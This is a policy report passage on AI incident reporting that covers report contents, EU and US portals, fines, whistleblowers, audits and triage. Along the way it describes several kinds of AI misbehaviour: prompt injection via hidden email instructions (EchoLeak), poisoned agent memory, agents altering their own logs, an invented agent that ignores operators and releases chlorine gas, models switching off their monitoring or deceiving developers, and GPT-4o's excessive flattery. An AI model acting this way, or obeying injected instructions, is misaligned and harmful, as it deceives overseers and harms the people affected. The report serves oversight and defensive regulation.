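Ezell and colleagues tried this out on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email. Researchers had found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft repaired the flaw. From the public notices, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had let the instructions through, but not whether the model had mistaken them for its user's requests or had recognized the difference and complied anyway. An engineer would repair these two faults differently. To decide between them, an investigator would need the logs, the documentation of the filters before and after the repair, and the reasoning trace, which is the text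 a model produces while working out what to do. The trace is imperfect evidence because it does not always match the process that led to the model's action.

Ezell and colleagues want only some of this information in the report. The report should identify the exact versions of the model and the system, and include the harmless parts of the logs and the settings an investigator would need to rerun the events. For each tool, it should describe what the agent could do with it and what access it required. The company would keep the complete logs and hand them over on request. These logs cover every tool call, the tool's response, and the tool's state before and after the call.

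The company should also keep a log of changes to the system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. An investigator who could see only the latest change would have missed that possibility.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) covers incidents in which somebody attacks an agent. Two of the group, acting as editors, compared official definitions of AI systems and agents and combined the views of 23 experts from universities and companies to produce a list of seventeen elements that a report may need. The list rests on the experts' judgement, and the paper does not test it on real incidents.

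The list has much in common with Ezell and colleagues' list but adds three subjects. The first is memory, meaning everything the agent read from or wrote to its stored notes, because an attacker can plant a false note long before it does any harm. The second is delegation, meaning the chain of people and agents who passed the task on, including whose permissions the agent was using at each step. The third is communication among agents, since several agents together can fail the way the three grid programs did.

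Several elements appear twice in the list, once as designed and once as they were in practice. An agent may have access to twelve tools and use only two. Its design may require a person to approve every payment, while in practice that person approves hundreds at a time without looking. A report that contains only the design will describe a well-supervised system, and an investigator will look for the fault in the wrong place.

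None of this helps if the logs are gone. The EU AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, once the postponed requirements apply. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify what to log about tools, memory or delegation, and that six months may pass before anyone recognises a slow attack. Signatories of the Code of Practice must keep what they gather about serious incidents for five years, but a company that wasn't already recording will have nothing to keep. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where agents handle money or dangerous information, even if nothing has gone wrong. That seems a sensible minimum, and a regulator could make it a legal requirement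 without extending storage for everyone else's chats.

### Personal data, trade secrets and security flaws

Detailed reports can expose sensitive information, because an agent's log contains whatever its user typed and whatever the agent read on the user's behalf. The hotel agent's log, for example, would include the suppliers' bank details. The usual remedy is to black out names or replace them with codes, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. Pustozerova and colleagues would therefore replace free text in standard reports with categories, each broad enough to cover several incidents, so that no entry points to one company or person.

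Reporting incidents only by category would protect privacy, but no list of categories written in advance would have included "the bank details slipped down by one row". Reports can record such details and still protect privacy if the authority receives the narrative and the public sees only the categories. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for publication, for reproducing an incident, and for use in court.

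Companies may also report less if they fear that their trade secrets will leak. Pustozerova and colleagues believe that such fears have already weakened oversight of the treaty against biological weapons. The Code of Practice applies the AI Act's confidentiality rules to the information that companies send to the AI Office. Ezell and colleagues would let investigators examine the most sensitive material, including the model itself, on the company's premises, so that it never enters a government database. EU aviation law requires authorities to remove identifying details from reports.

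Publishing only totals can still leak information about the reports. A competitor could file fake reports, subtract them from the published total, and learn something about the real ones. Someone could even attack a company that must report incidents in order to force its secrets into a report.

Until the company repairs the fault, people can use a report of how somebody tricked an agent to do it again. The first report can state that an email triggered the incident but leave out the email's text, which can follow after the repair. Pustozerova and colleagues also list among their elements the authentication tokens that the agent used, which work much like passwords. A report should never include the tokens themselves. A reference number for each token is enough to trace who did what, and nobody could use a stolen report to get into accounts.

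An attacker who controls an agent may have it alter its own logs, so the logs need to be stored where the agent cannot write to them. If an authority uses AI to read incoming reports, hidden instructions in a log excerpt might manipulate the authority's system as they did the company's. Pustozerova and colleagues treat most of these dangers as open research problems, and their remedies are largely untried for AI incidents.

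### A worked example

The following incident is invented. In 2029, a German city's housing office uses a product called Tessel Renewals to process annual renewals of housing benefit. One of the product's two agents reads incoming mail, and the other decides whether each claim continues. On 26 March the April payments go out, and the next morning dozens of tenants call to say that theirs is missing. Deciding eligibility for public benefits is a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the provider reports the incident a day later. The table shows the provider's first and final reports.

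| Field | First report, 28 March 2029 | Final report, 25 May 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Report type | Initial; next report by 11 April | Final, reportable; follows updates of 11 April and 9 May |
| System | Tessel Renewals 4.2.1. Version of the underlying model unknown; we have asked its developer | Same product. Underlying model: release of 12 January, unchanged throughout |
| Dates | Start: 6 March (estimated). Detection: 27 March, 09:10. End: unknown | Start: 5 March, 10:42. Detection: 27 March, 09:10. End: 27 April |
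| What the system did | Closed claims of tenants who still qualified | Closed 346 claims and suspended 66 because tenants had not answered a reminder within 14 days. The office allows two months |
| Harm | Loss of income; possible breach of fundamental-rights law. About 350 households (estimated from 380 closures in March, against about 30 in a normal month) | 412 households, 1,003 people (known). The first estimate left out suspended claims. €131,840 arrived up to nine days late; 57 households missed their rent. Landlords sent nine notices to quit and have withdrawn them all |
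| Still running? | Yes, but unable to close or suspend claims since 27 March, 11:25 | Yes, with all functions since 27 April |
| Cause | Suspected: update 4.2.1, installed on 6 March | Not the update. A landlord's letter stated that a tenancy would end if the tenant did not reply within 14 days. The mail agent saved this in shared memory as a general rule, and the renewals agent applied it to every claim. Version 4.0, installed on 15 January, had first let the mail agent write to that memory |
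| Human approval | Designed: a clerk approves each closure. Actual: unknown | Actual: since 1 February, clerks had approved up to 60 closures with one click |
| Tools and permissions | Case files (read and write); payment system (stop and resume payments); letters | Same. Both agents used one shared office account, so the payment records do not show which clerk approved what |
| Other customers | 14 offices use version 4.2.1; we warned them today | We checked all 14. Two had false rules in memory, which had not yet affected a payment |
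| Evidence | Logs since 1 March, copied to storage that the agents cannot reach | Attached without names: the letter, the memory entry, the messages between the agents. We will keep full logs until May 2034 |
| Response | The office will pay all affected households by 4 April | The mail agent can no longer write to shared memory. Clerks approve closures one at a time. In a test with this letter and 200 others, the agents stored no new rules |

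The first report named the wrong update as the cause and undercounted the households, but it was still worth sending on 28 March. The authority learned from it which product to ask about and that fourteen other offices were using it. If the provider had waited to report until it was sure of the cause, the two offices with false rules in memory might have stopped payments to their own tenants.

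## Who receives reports and how the portals work

Under the AI Act, the provider in the housing-benefit example would report to a market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. These national authorities check whether products on sale comply with EU law, and one country may have several. For AI in banking, the authority is normally the financial supervisor, and for police and border systems it is usually the data-protection authority. Reports about the most capable general-purpose models go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, so one report covers the whole EU.

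In the United States, state offices receive the reports. California's go to its Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the department that regulates the state's banks and insurers.

| Receiver | How to file | Who else may see the report | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
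| National market surveillance authorities (EU) | The Commission's form for high-risk systems, still a draft | The Commission; bodies that protect fundamental rights, if the incident breached them | The AI Act does not require publication |
| AI Office (EU) | The Commission's form for general-purpose models | National authorities, where appropriate | The AI Act does not require publication |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Online portal, open to developers and the public | Other state and federal bodies, if the office chooses | Anonymous totals once a year from 2027 |
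| DIGIT (New York) | Online portal, open to developers and the public | Other government bodies, if DIGIT chooses | Anonymous totals once a year from 2028 |

The American forms are far shorter than the European ones. California's statute, reproduced by CounselStack, and New York's, published by the New York State Senate as *Section 1422*, both require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of its model. A lawyer could complete either form within an hour, but officials will have to ask for any further detail.

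California's portal belongs to the state's cybersecurity centre. It also takes the periodic summaries of internal-use risk (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The state has not settled how to sort the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape California's system for years. The number of reports may also grow, because in September 2026 the governor asked the Office of Emergency Services and another agency to propose ways of making loss-of-control incidents reportable (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

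New York opened its portal on 10 November 2026. Large developers must register there by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The 24-hour alert about an imminent danger goes to the police or another suitable authority. This alert does not replace the report to DIGIT, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT must review every report from a developer, but the statute lets it leave reports from the public unread. It may need to do so, since it announced its first full-time appointment only in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

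No federal office has a comparable role yet. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, reports would go to the Department of Homeland Security, while other proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Australia also plans an AI safety regulator.

### The EU's reporting platform, step by step

Some features of the Single Reporting Platform, the EU's cybersecurity hub for makers of digital products, would carry over to AI. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it under the Cyber Resilience Act. Suppose a Dutch company sells door locks with an AI voice assistant, and at nine on a Monday morning it learns that burglars are opening the locks with recorded voices.

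An employee logs in with a personal EU account and registers as the company's representative, which takes a few minutes. She then has to choose a national response team, a government unit that handles computer security incidents. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this is normally the team in the country where the company makes most of its product security decisions, here the Netherlands. If she picks the wrong team, it may invalidate the report, in which case she has to file again.

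She must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the company need only indicate that it has a reportable event and list the member states where the product is available. The warning goes to the Dutch team and ENISA. The Dutch team alerts the other countries where the locks are on sale and gives some of the information to the authorities that enforce the law. She must send a fuller notification by nine on Thursday and a final report within fourteen days of a fix becoming available.

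The Dutch team also checks that the employee represents the company, but she can file up to twenty reports before the check becomes compulsory. This keeps a new user from missing the first deadline. It also means an impostor could probably file a few false reports in a company's name.

If spreading the details would be dangerous, for example because no fix exists yet, the company can claim exceptional circumstances. The national team may then hold the report back from other countries, and ENISA at first sees only part of it. ENISA will publish a trends report every two years, with the first due by September 2028. It also adds vulnerabilities to a public European database once manufacturers have fixed them.

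Six days before companies had to begin using the platform, ENISA had not published its web address, ComplexDiscovery reported. In October 2026 the platform was still available only in English, and large manufacturers had to type in every report because they could not connect their own systems to it. It did not yet accept voluntary reports or near misses. One of its reminders also gave the wrong deadline, because the platform counts 48 hours from when the company submits its early warning. If the lock maker sent its warning at eleven on Monday, the platform would show the next report as due at eleven on Wednesday, 22 hours before the legal deadline.

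If the platform is down, a company should wait to file its report until it is back, but may contact its national team directly in the meantime. This delay is acceptable for paperwork but less so when an attack is in progress.

From March 2027, financial firms in Britain will use a single form to report operational incidents to their regulators. An AI error that stopped a bank's payments would go on the same form as any other serious outage.

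### One portal for the EU or one for each country

In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the single platform to other EU laws, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A company that suffers a cyberattack may have to tell one authority about the disruption, another about the leaked personal data and, if it is a bank, a third about the failure of its computers. Under the proposal, ENISA would run one entry point that passes all these notices to the right national authorities. *Regulatory Simplification*, by the telecoms company Telefónica, points out that the proposal did not cover AI incidents. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argues in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that the AI Act should be included, with one template for every law.

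The Commission made its case for the portal in slides for the member states (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). It described the portal as a conduit that would leave contacts between companies and national authorities unchanged. National platforms could connect to the portal, which need not store reports centrally and would fix some faults of the current platform. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* mentions connections to companies' own systems and a requirement for another way to file when the portal is down.

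The portal would also be fairly cheap. The Commission estimated that it would cost €6 million to build, plus €500,000 for each law added, and need eight staff. A national platform covering only two or three laws would cost €150,000 to €1.5 million, sometimes more, and need two to four staff. If all 27 countries built one, they would spend roughly €4 million to €40 million in total and need 54 to 108 staff. This comparison is too favourable to the EU portal, because some countries already have platforms and would need to pay to connect them.

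Six governments, including those of France and Germany, responded in March 2026 with the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). National response teams take reports from victims of attacks and also help them, and the six feared that moving the reports to an EU portal would weaken trust built over years. They argued that most firms operate in only one country or a few, so a portal would complicate reporting for them and simplify little. They also warned that storing incident reports from 27 countries in one place would attract attackers, and that everyone would depend on the portal staying online. The six wanted the EU to align its deadlines, templates and definitions first. Instead of the portal, they suggested an ENISA website that would tell companies where to report.

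The Commission had already offered an answer on storage, since a portal that forwards reports without keeping them leaves much less for an attacker to steal. Its answer on the order of reform is weaker. If one law requires a report within 24 hours and another within 72, with different questions, people using a single portal would still have to fill in two forms.

The Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, sided with the six countries on the main point. Its position, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026), would give each member state its own entry point for incidents under different EU laws, with an EU information point to help companies find it. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* adds that the text would further harmonise notifications and clarify how cross-border incidents are handled. CENTR, an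 association of Europe's internet domain registries, had earlier complained that governments were reducing the national entry points to mere information points, and that few countries had a working one.

None of this is law. Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to netzpolitik.org's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and negotiations can begin only after that.

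The six governments' argument about trust is weaker for AI incidents. A hospital under cyberattack calls its national response team because the team can help, but a provider whose hiring tool has discriminated will get no comparable help from the market surveillance authority, whose job is to enforce the rules. The location of the portal also matters less than whether the first receiver forwards the report. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, one report reaches every country concerned, and national portals could do the same if the law required their operators to forward reports.

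### One incident under several regimes

Suppose that in January 2028 a Californian company launches an agent that controls chlorine dosing at waterworks. Customers install the software on their own machines, and the software relies on the company's frontier model, which the EU classes as having systemic risk. The company has customers in New York. Its largest European office is in Dublin, but it makes its security decisions in San Francisco. In June, attackers hide instructions in a maintenance log. The agent releases chlorine gas at one plant in Belgium and another in France, ignores the operators' commands for two hours, and puts nine workers in hospital with lung damage. The company learns of this at 9 a.m. Brussels time on Monday 5 June, after the plants have cut the agent off.

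| Rule | Receiver | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Irish response team and ENISA, through the EU platform | Tuesday 6 June, 09:00 |
| New York RAISE Act | DIGIT | Thursday 8 June, 09:00 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Belgian market surveillance authority | 20 June |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | French market surveillance authority | 20 June |
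| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 20 June |

The company takes no security decisions in the EU, so its report under the Cyber Resilience Act goes to the country where it has most of its EU employees, which is Ireland. Illinois, which has the same definition as New York, would probably require a seventh report. The two waterworks would have to file their own reports under the EU's network security law.

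The Irish team would send its copy on to Belgium and France. Response teams in both countries could therefore know about the attack on Tuesday, while the authorities responsible for the AI system might not hear about it for two weeks. None of these rules requires anyone in Europe to tell California, so officials there could learn of the accident from the news long before the company has to notify them.

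The reports would also be inconsistent. On Tuesday the company does not know the cause, by Thursday it suspects the maintenance log, and on 20 June it is sure. Each version may be honest, but a lawyer suing the company could present the changes as concealment. The company's own lawyers will expect this and put as little as possible in the early reports, so the officials who need details most urgently will receive the least information.

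The Commission's portal, as proposed, would not remove any of the six reports, because it would not cover the AI Act or merge the American filings. If it covered the AI Act, it could combine the four European reports into one, leaving three in all. In the United States, New York's law already allows DIGIT to accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own if the federal rule is at least equivalent. The developer would then send DIGIT a copy of the federal report. So far Congress has passed no such rule.

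### Public databases and dashboards

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from three public collections, none of which belongs to a regulator. Anyone can submit a news article or other public account to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project. Its editors check the submission and either add it to an existing incident or open a new entry. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect news stories from around the world, group those about the same event and classify them. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by kind of risk and severity of harm, so it omits any incident the database lacks.

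These collections contain only incidents that have been made public. If a model switches off its monitoring inside a laboratory and an engineer fixes the problem, there is no article to submit. Even well-known incidents usually appear without the logs or the model version, because journalists rarely have them. The counts are also hard to interpret, since a rise may reflect more accidents or more press coverage of AI. The collections are still useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, and regulators can use them to find incidents that a company should have reported but did not.

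As far as is publicly known, no regulator runs a live dashboard of AI incidents. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration comes closest. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and it has published the individual reports, with the companies' names, as publicly downloadable files. It updates the files periodically, and companies may withhold parts of their accounts as confidential. A dashboard of general AI incidents would have little to show because so few events are reportable yet, and a state office that gets five reports a year can keep them in a spreadsheet.

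### Confidential or public

The reports that regulators receive will mostly stay secret. New York exempts them from public-records requests, and its yearly summary will leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. If a developer reports an incident on 2 January 2027, the public may not learn of it until a year later, and then only as part of an anonymous total. The summary may still not hide the developer's identity, because very few companies train models above the threshold. If it mentioned one case of a model deceiving its developer, readers would try to guess which company was involved.

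Secrecy protects trade secrets and helps keep unrepaired flaws from attackers, but it also keeps the warning from other companies with the same flaw, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted on the report. The Cyber Resilience Act sensibly keeps the details of vulnerabilities confidential while they are dangerous and has them published after the fix. A regulator could do the same with AI incidents and, a few weeks after the repair, publish a short account that names the system. Some reports would have to stay confidential for longer, such as those describing how a model helped someone towards a biological weapon.

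### A security agency or a civil regulator

California's emergency office is a reasonable place to report stolen weights or an agent loose on other people's computers, because it has a cybersecurity centre and works with the police. It would be poorly placed to judge why a recruitment program rejects mothers, which requires knowledge of employment law. The EU's market surveillance authorities are better suited to cases like that, but many of them would be slow and badly equipped during an attack. Security agencies tend to keep what they learn to themselves, which makes it harder for other developers to learn from an accident.

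It also matters whether the receiver can punish the company. In California the emergency office takes the reports and only the Attorney General can seek penalties, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains. New York's separation is less firm. The statute requires DIGIT to consider passing reports to the Attorney General, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the department that receives the reports would also have the power to order a shutdown. That would save time in an emergency, but it would give companies that are unsure whether an event is reportable another reason to decide it is not.

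Several receivers can share one portal, which is probably the best arrangement for AI. The company would describe the event once and mark the kind of harm, and the portal would send a stolen-weights report to the security agency and a discrimination report to the equality body. Each would see the facts it needs, and a small team could look for patterns across all the reports. The portal would need strict limits on who can open each report, since it would hold some of AI companies' most sensitive information. It would also need a telephone line staffed at night, because a company whose AI agent is still doing damage should be able to report it even if the website is down.

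## Getting complete reports and using them

After an incident, a company can stay silent, report it late, or send a report too vague to act on. Lawmakers have four main tools against this: fines, protection for employees who speak up, leniency for people who report honestly, and outside audits. For AI, most of these tools are too new to judge, so the best evidence comes from cars, medical devices and aviation.

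### Why a company might stay silent

Reporting an incident can bring a developer questions from officials, a lawsuit and bad headlines, while not reporting it hurts the developer only if someone finds out. Suppose a Californian developer's lawyers put the chance of discovery at 10% and expect the state to seek its maximum fine of $1 million. The expected fine is $100,000, which may be less than the cost of answering an investigation.

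A vague report is safer still for the company. The American state forms ask for only a short statement, so a developer whose model had switched off its own monitoring could write that "an internal tool behaved unexpectedly". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but does not have to, and the New York State Senate used the same word. The vague first report may therefore be the only one.

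A company can also avoid having anything to report by testing less. OpenAI proposed a remedy after the Hugging Face break-in when it asked California to make developers monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### Fines

The maximum fines differ widely. The last column of the table shows what they would be for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

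| Rule | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force for general-purpose models; little effect on high-risk systems before December 2027 | 3% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | Applies from January 2027 | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
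| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | Signed July 2026 | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| US order on automated-vehicle crashes | About $28,000 a day per violation, up to about $139 million | In force | 0.7% |

The state fines were once higher. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed $10 million, and $30 million for a repeat violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A large developer could treat the present fines as a minor business expense. The road-safety fine is better designed because it grows with each day of delay, which gives a company that has missed its deadline a reason to report anyway.

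Hiding an incident also needs to carry a larger fine than having one, because a company that expects the same punishment either way has little reason to come forward. The AI Act has a separate fine, of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for giving national authorities incomplete or misleading answers to a request. That fine doesn't clearly apply to a vague first report that nobody requested, so officials should follow up with written questions.

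### Employees and contractors

The people most likely to know about a hidden incident work for the company. In California, any employee who reasonably believes that the company has missed a required incident report can tell the authorities, and the law forbids the company from retaliating. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this also gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have filed a report, to prevent needless complaints.

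The protection is narrower for dangers that break no law. In those cases it covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who foresees thirty deaths, too few to count as catastrophic, would have to report a broken rule to be protected. The state can fine a company just $10,000 for retaliating, but an employee can also sue for damages, and the company then has to prove that it acted for another reason.

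SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill. AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the first people to see an incident may be the easiest to dismiss. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the law also leaves out consultants and external auditors. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers contractors, and even relatives who might suffer retaliation.

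Illinois protects much the same employees as California, but also lets them go directly to the state agency that receives incident reports. Both states require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

### Leniency for honest reporters

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

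The US aviation regulator responded by paying for a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send it around 100,000 reports a year. NASA removes the names and warns airlines and airports about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days will usually escape a fine or suspension, but this doesn't apply to crimes or accidents. Part of the system's appeal is that NASA can't punish anyone. The system can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary, and some pilots probably report mainly to protect their licences.

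The EU combines compulsory and voluntary reporting in aviation under Regulation 376/2014. Staff must report listed events to their employer within 72 hours, and the employer has another 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send its first analysis within 30 days and the final results normally within three months. Under "just culture", staff don't face punishment for honest mistakes, but they do for gross negligence or deliberate violations. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the regulation as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with leniency, and suggest a similar approach for Article 73. They give no figures on whether staff report more because of the regulation.

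Aviation's leniency protects individuals, while the AI laws put the duty to report on companies. A pilot who admits a mistake may lose very little, but a company that admits one may lose customers even if it is never fined, so leniency alone would probably work less well for AI companies than for pilots. A regulator could protect the engineer who reports internally, reduce the company's fine for a prompt and full report, and keep the highest fines for concealment. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for outside researchers who test models, since they can find problems that a company has missed or kept quiet about.

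### Outside audits

Fines and leniency affect what a company chooses to report. An auditor can check for omissions by comparing the company's internal records with the reports it filed. Suppose a developer logged 1,200 internal safety problems in a year and reported none. If an auditor examined a random 100 and found two that the law required the company to report, the auditor would estimate that about 24 reports were missing. The estimate would be rough, but the two cases would justify checking all 1,200.

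Illinois is the only state that requires audits of AI developers, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or receive payment that depends on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

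However, the audit covers only the section of the Act on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The duty to report incidents is in the next section, so the auditor doesn't have to check it. The audit does touch on incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor must check that the developer follows it. But an auditor could confirm that a procedure exists without comparing any log entries with the reports. Yet Illinois will accept a federal law as a substitute for its own only if that law requires audits of incident reporting. Legislators could fix this by adding a reference to the reporting section to the Act's audit clause.

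New York's bill originally required outside auditors too, but legislators dropped the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California has passed laws that create a way to validate AI auditors. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises an independent external auditor for each. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the auditor will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work, and will report to a committee of the company's board. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month.

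Those audits could improve reporting by helping companies detect more incidents. But the accord is voluntary, and a board could learn from an audit that its company had missed a serious incident and not tell any authority. An audit meant to check incident reports should include a sample of internal records, and its results should go to the office that receives the reports.

### Cars and medical devices

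The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes under a Standing General Order. The order covers crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. NHTSA extended the first deadline to five days in 2025.

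In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. This doesn't show that Teslas were more dangerous, because Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other manufacturers learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA also didn't know how far each company's cars had driven with the system on. The order gave officials crashes to investigate that they might otherwise have missed, but it made companies that monitored their cars closely look worse than those that didn't.

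Late and incomplete reports remained a problem. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. The company has also routinely withheld its written descriptions of crashes as confidential, so the public can count the crashes but can't tell what happened in them.

Since the 1980s, medical device makers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally within 30 days. In 1986, congressional auditors found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Hospitals had no duty to report until Congress introduced one in 1990. The auditors' finding suggests that an AI law that covers only developers will miss much of what their customers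 see.

More recent research shows that a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee usable data. In the *BMJ* (2025), Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. Around 71% were on time, about 14% were late, and the rest lacked the valid dates needed to tell. In *npj Digital Medicine* (2025), Babic and colleagues studied the reports on roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the FDA's system was not good enough to judge whether such devices were safe and effective. The system is designed to record distinct events, such as a pump stopping. If a program that reads scans gradually becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed, there may be no single day on which a doctor notices a malfunction.

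### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

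Cruise told officials about the crash the next day, but it left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA, and the footage it showed journalists ended before the taxi moved again. Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the company's permits for driverless cars. The DMV later said that the video shown in that meeting ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. The DMV received the full footage about ten days after the meeting.

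On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. It found that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

In January 2024, lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate reported that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. Staff had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging and never mentioned it aloud, and a poor internet connection may have spoiled the video in some meetings. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

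The fines came much later. In 2024, Cruise settled with California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, for $112,500. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million that September and imposed closer reporting requirements. In November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

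Official statistics counted the crash as reported from the first day, although the reports left out the most important fact. The DMV discovered the omission because two agencies compared what Cruise had told them, and it could settle the matter because there was a recording. AI regulators could also compare reports and obtain recordings. California and New York may share the reports they receive with other authorities, but neither has to, and they don't ask for logs on their forms. For serious incidents, the company should have to hand over the raw record and state in writing what the system did after the first failure, so that officials don't have to spot it in a video.

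### Sorting reports and warning others

An authority that receives a report must first find out whether the system is still causing harm. If it is, an official should phone the company at once. Otherwise the official can check the report for gaps, set a deadline for the missing facts and look for similar cases. NASA's staff, for example, read each aviation report soon after it arrives to catch urgent hazards, and analyse the rest later.

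Incidents with similar causes may look different on the form. Suppose that a month after the invented Tessel incident, in which an agent turned a landlord's letter into a rule for every housing claim, an Austrian health insurer reports that its agent has rejected 90 patients. One clinic had written that it would not treat patients without a referral, and the agent had applied this to every clinic. The two products come from different providers, and the forms show different sectors and harms. An official who reads both narratives would notice that each agent had stored a sentence from incoming mail as a general rule. The authority could then tell every provider whose agents read outside mail to search the agents' memory for such rules, without naming either company.

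Trends are harder to see, because a rising number of reports may mean only that more people use the technology. If a product causes ten incidents in a million tasks one year and twenty in four million the next, the number of incidents has doubled but the risk per task has halved. Authorities would therefore need companies to report how much people use their systems.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrowed a method from epidemiologists, who also work with late and incomplete reports. They place each type of incident in one of six phases:

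- no known cases
- rare cases
- rapid growth without effective controls
- a steady high level without effective controls
- a steady level that controls have reduced
- rare cases under effective controls

An authority could monitor incident types with few or no cases and investigate those whose case numbers are growing quickly or have settled at a high level.

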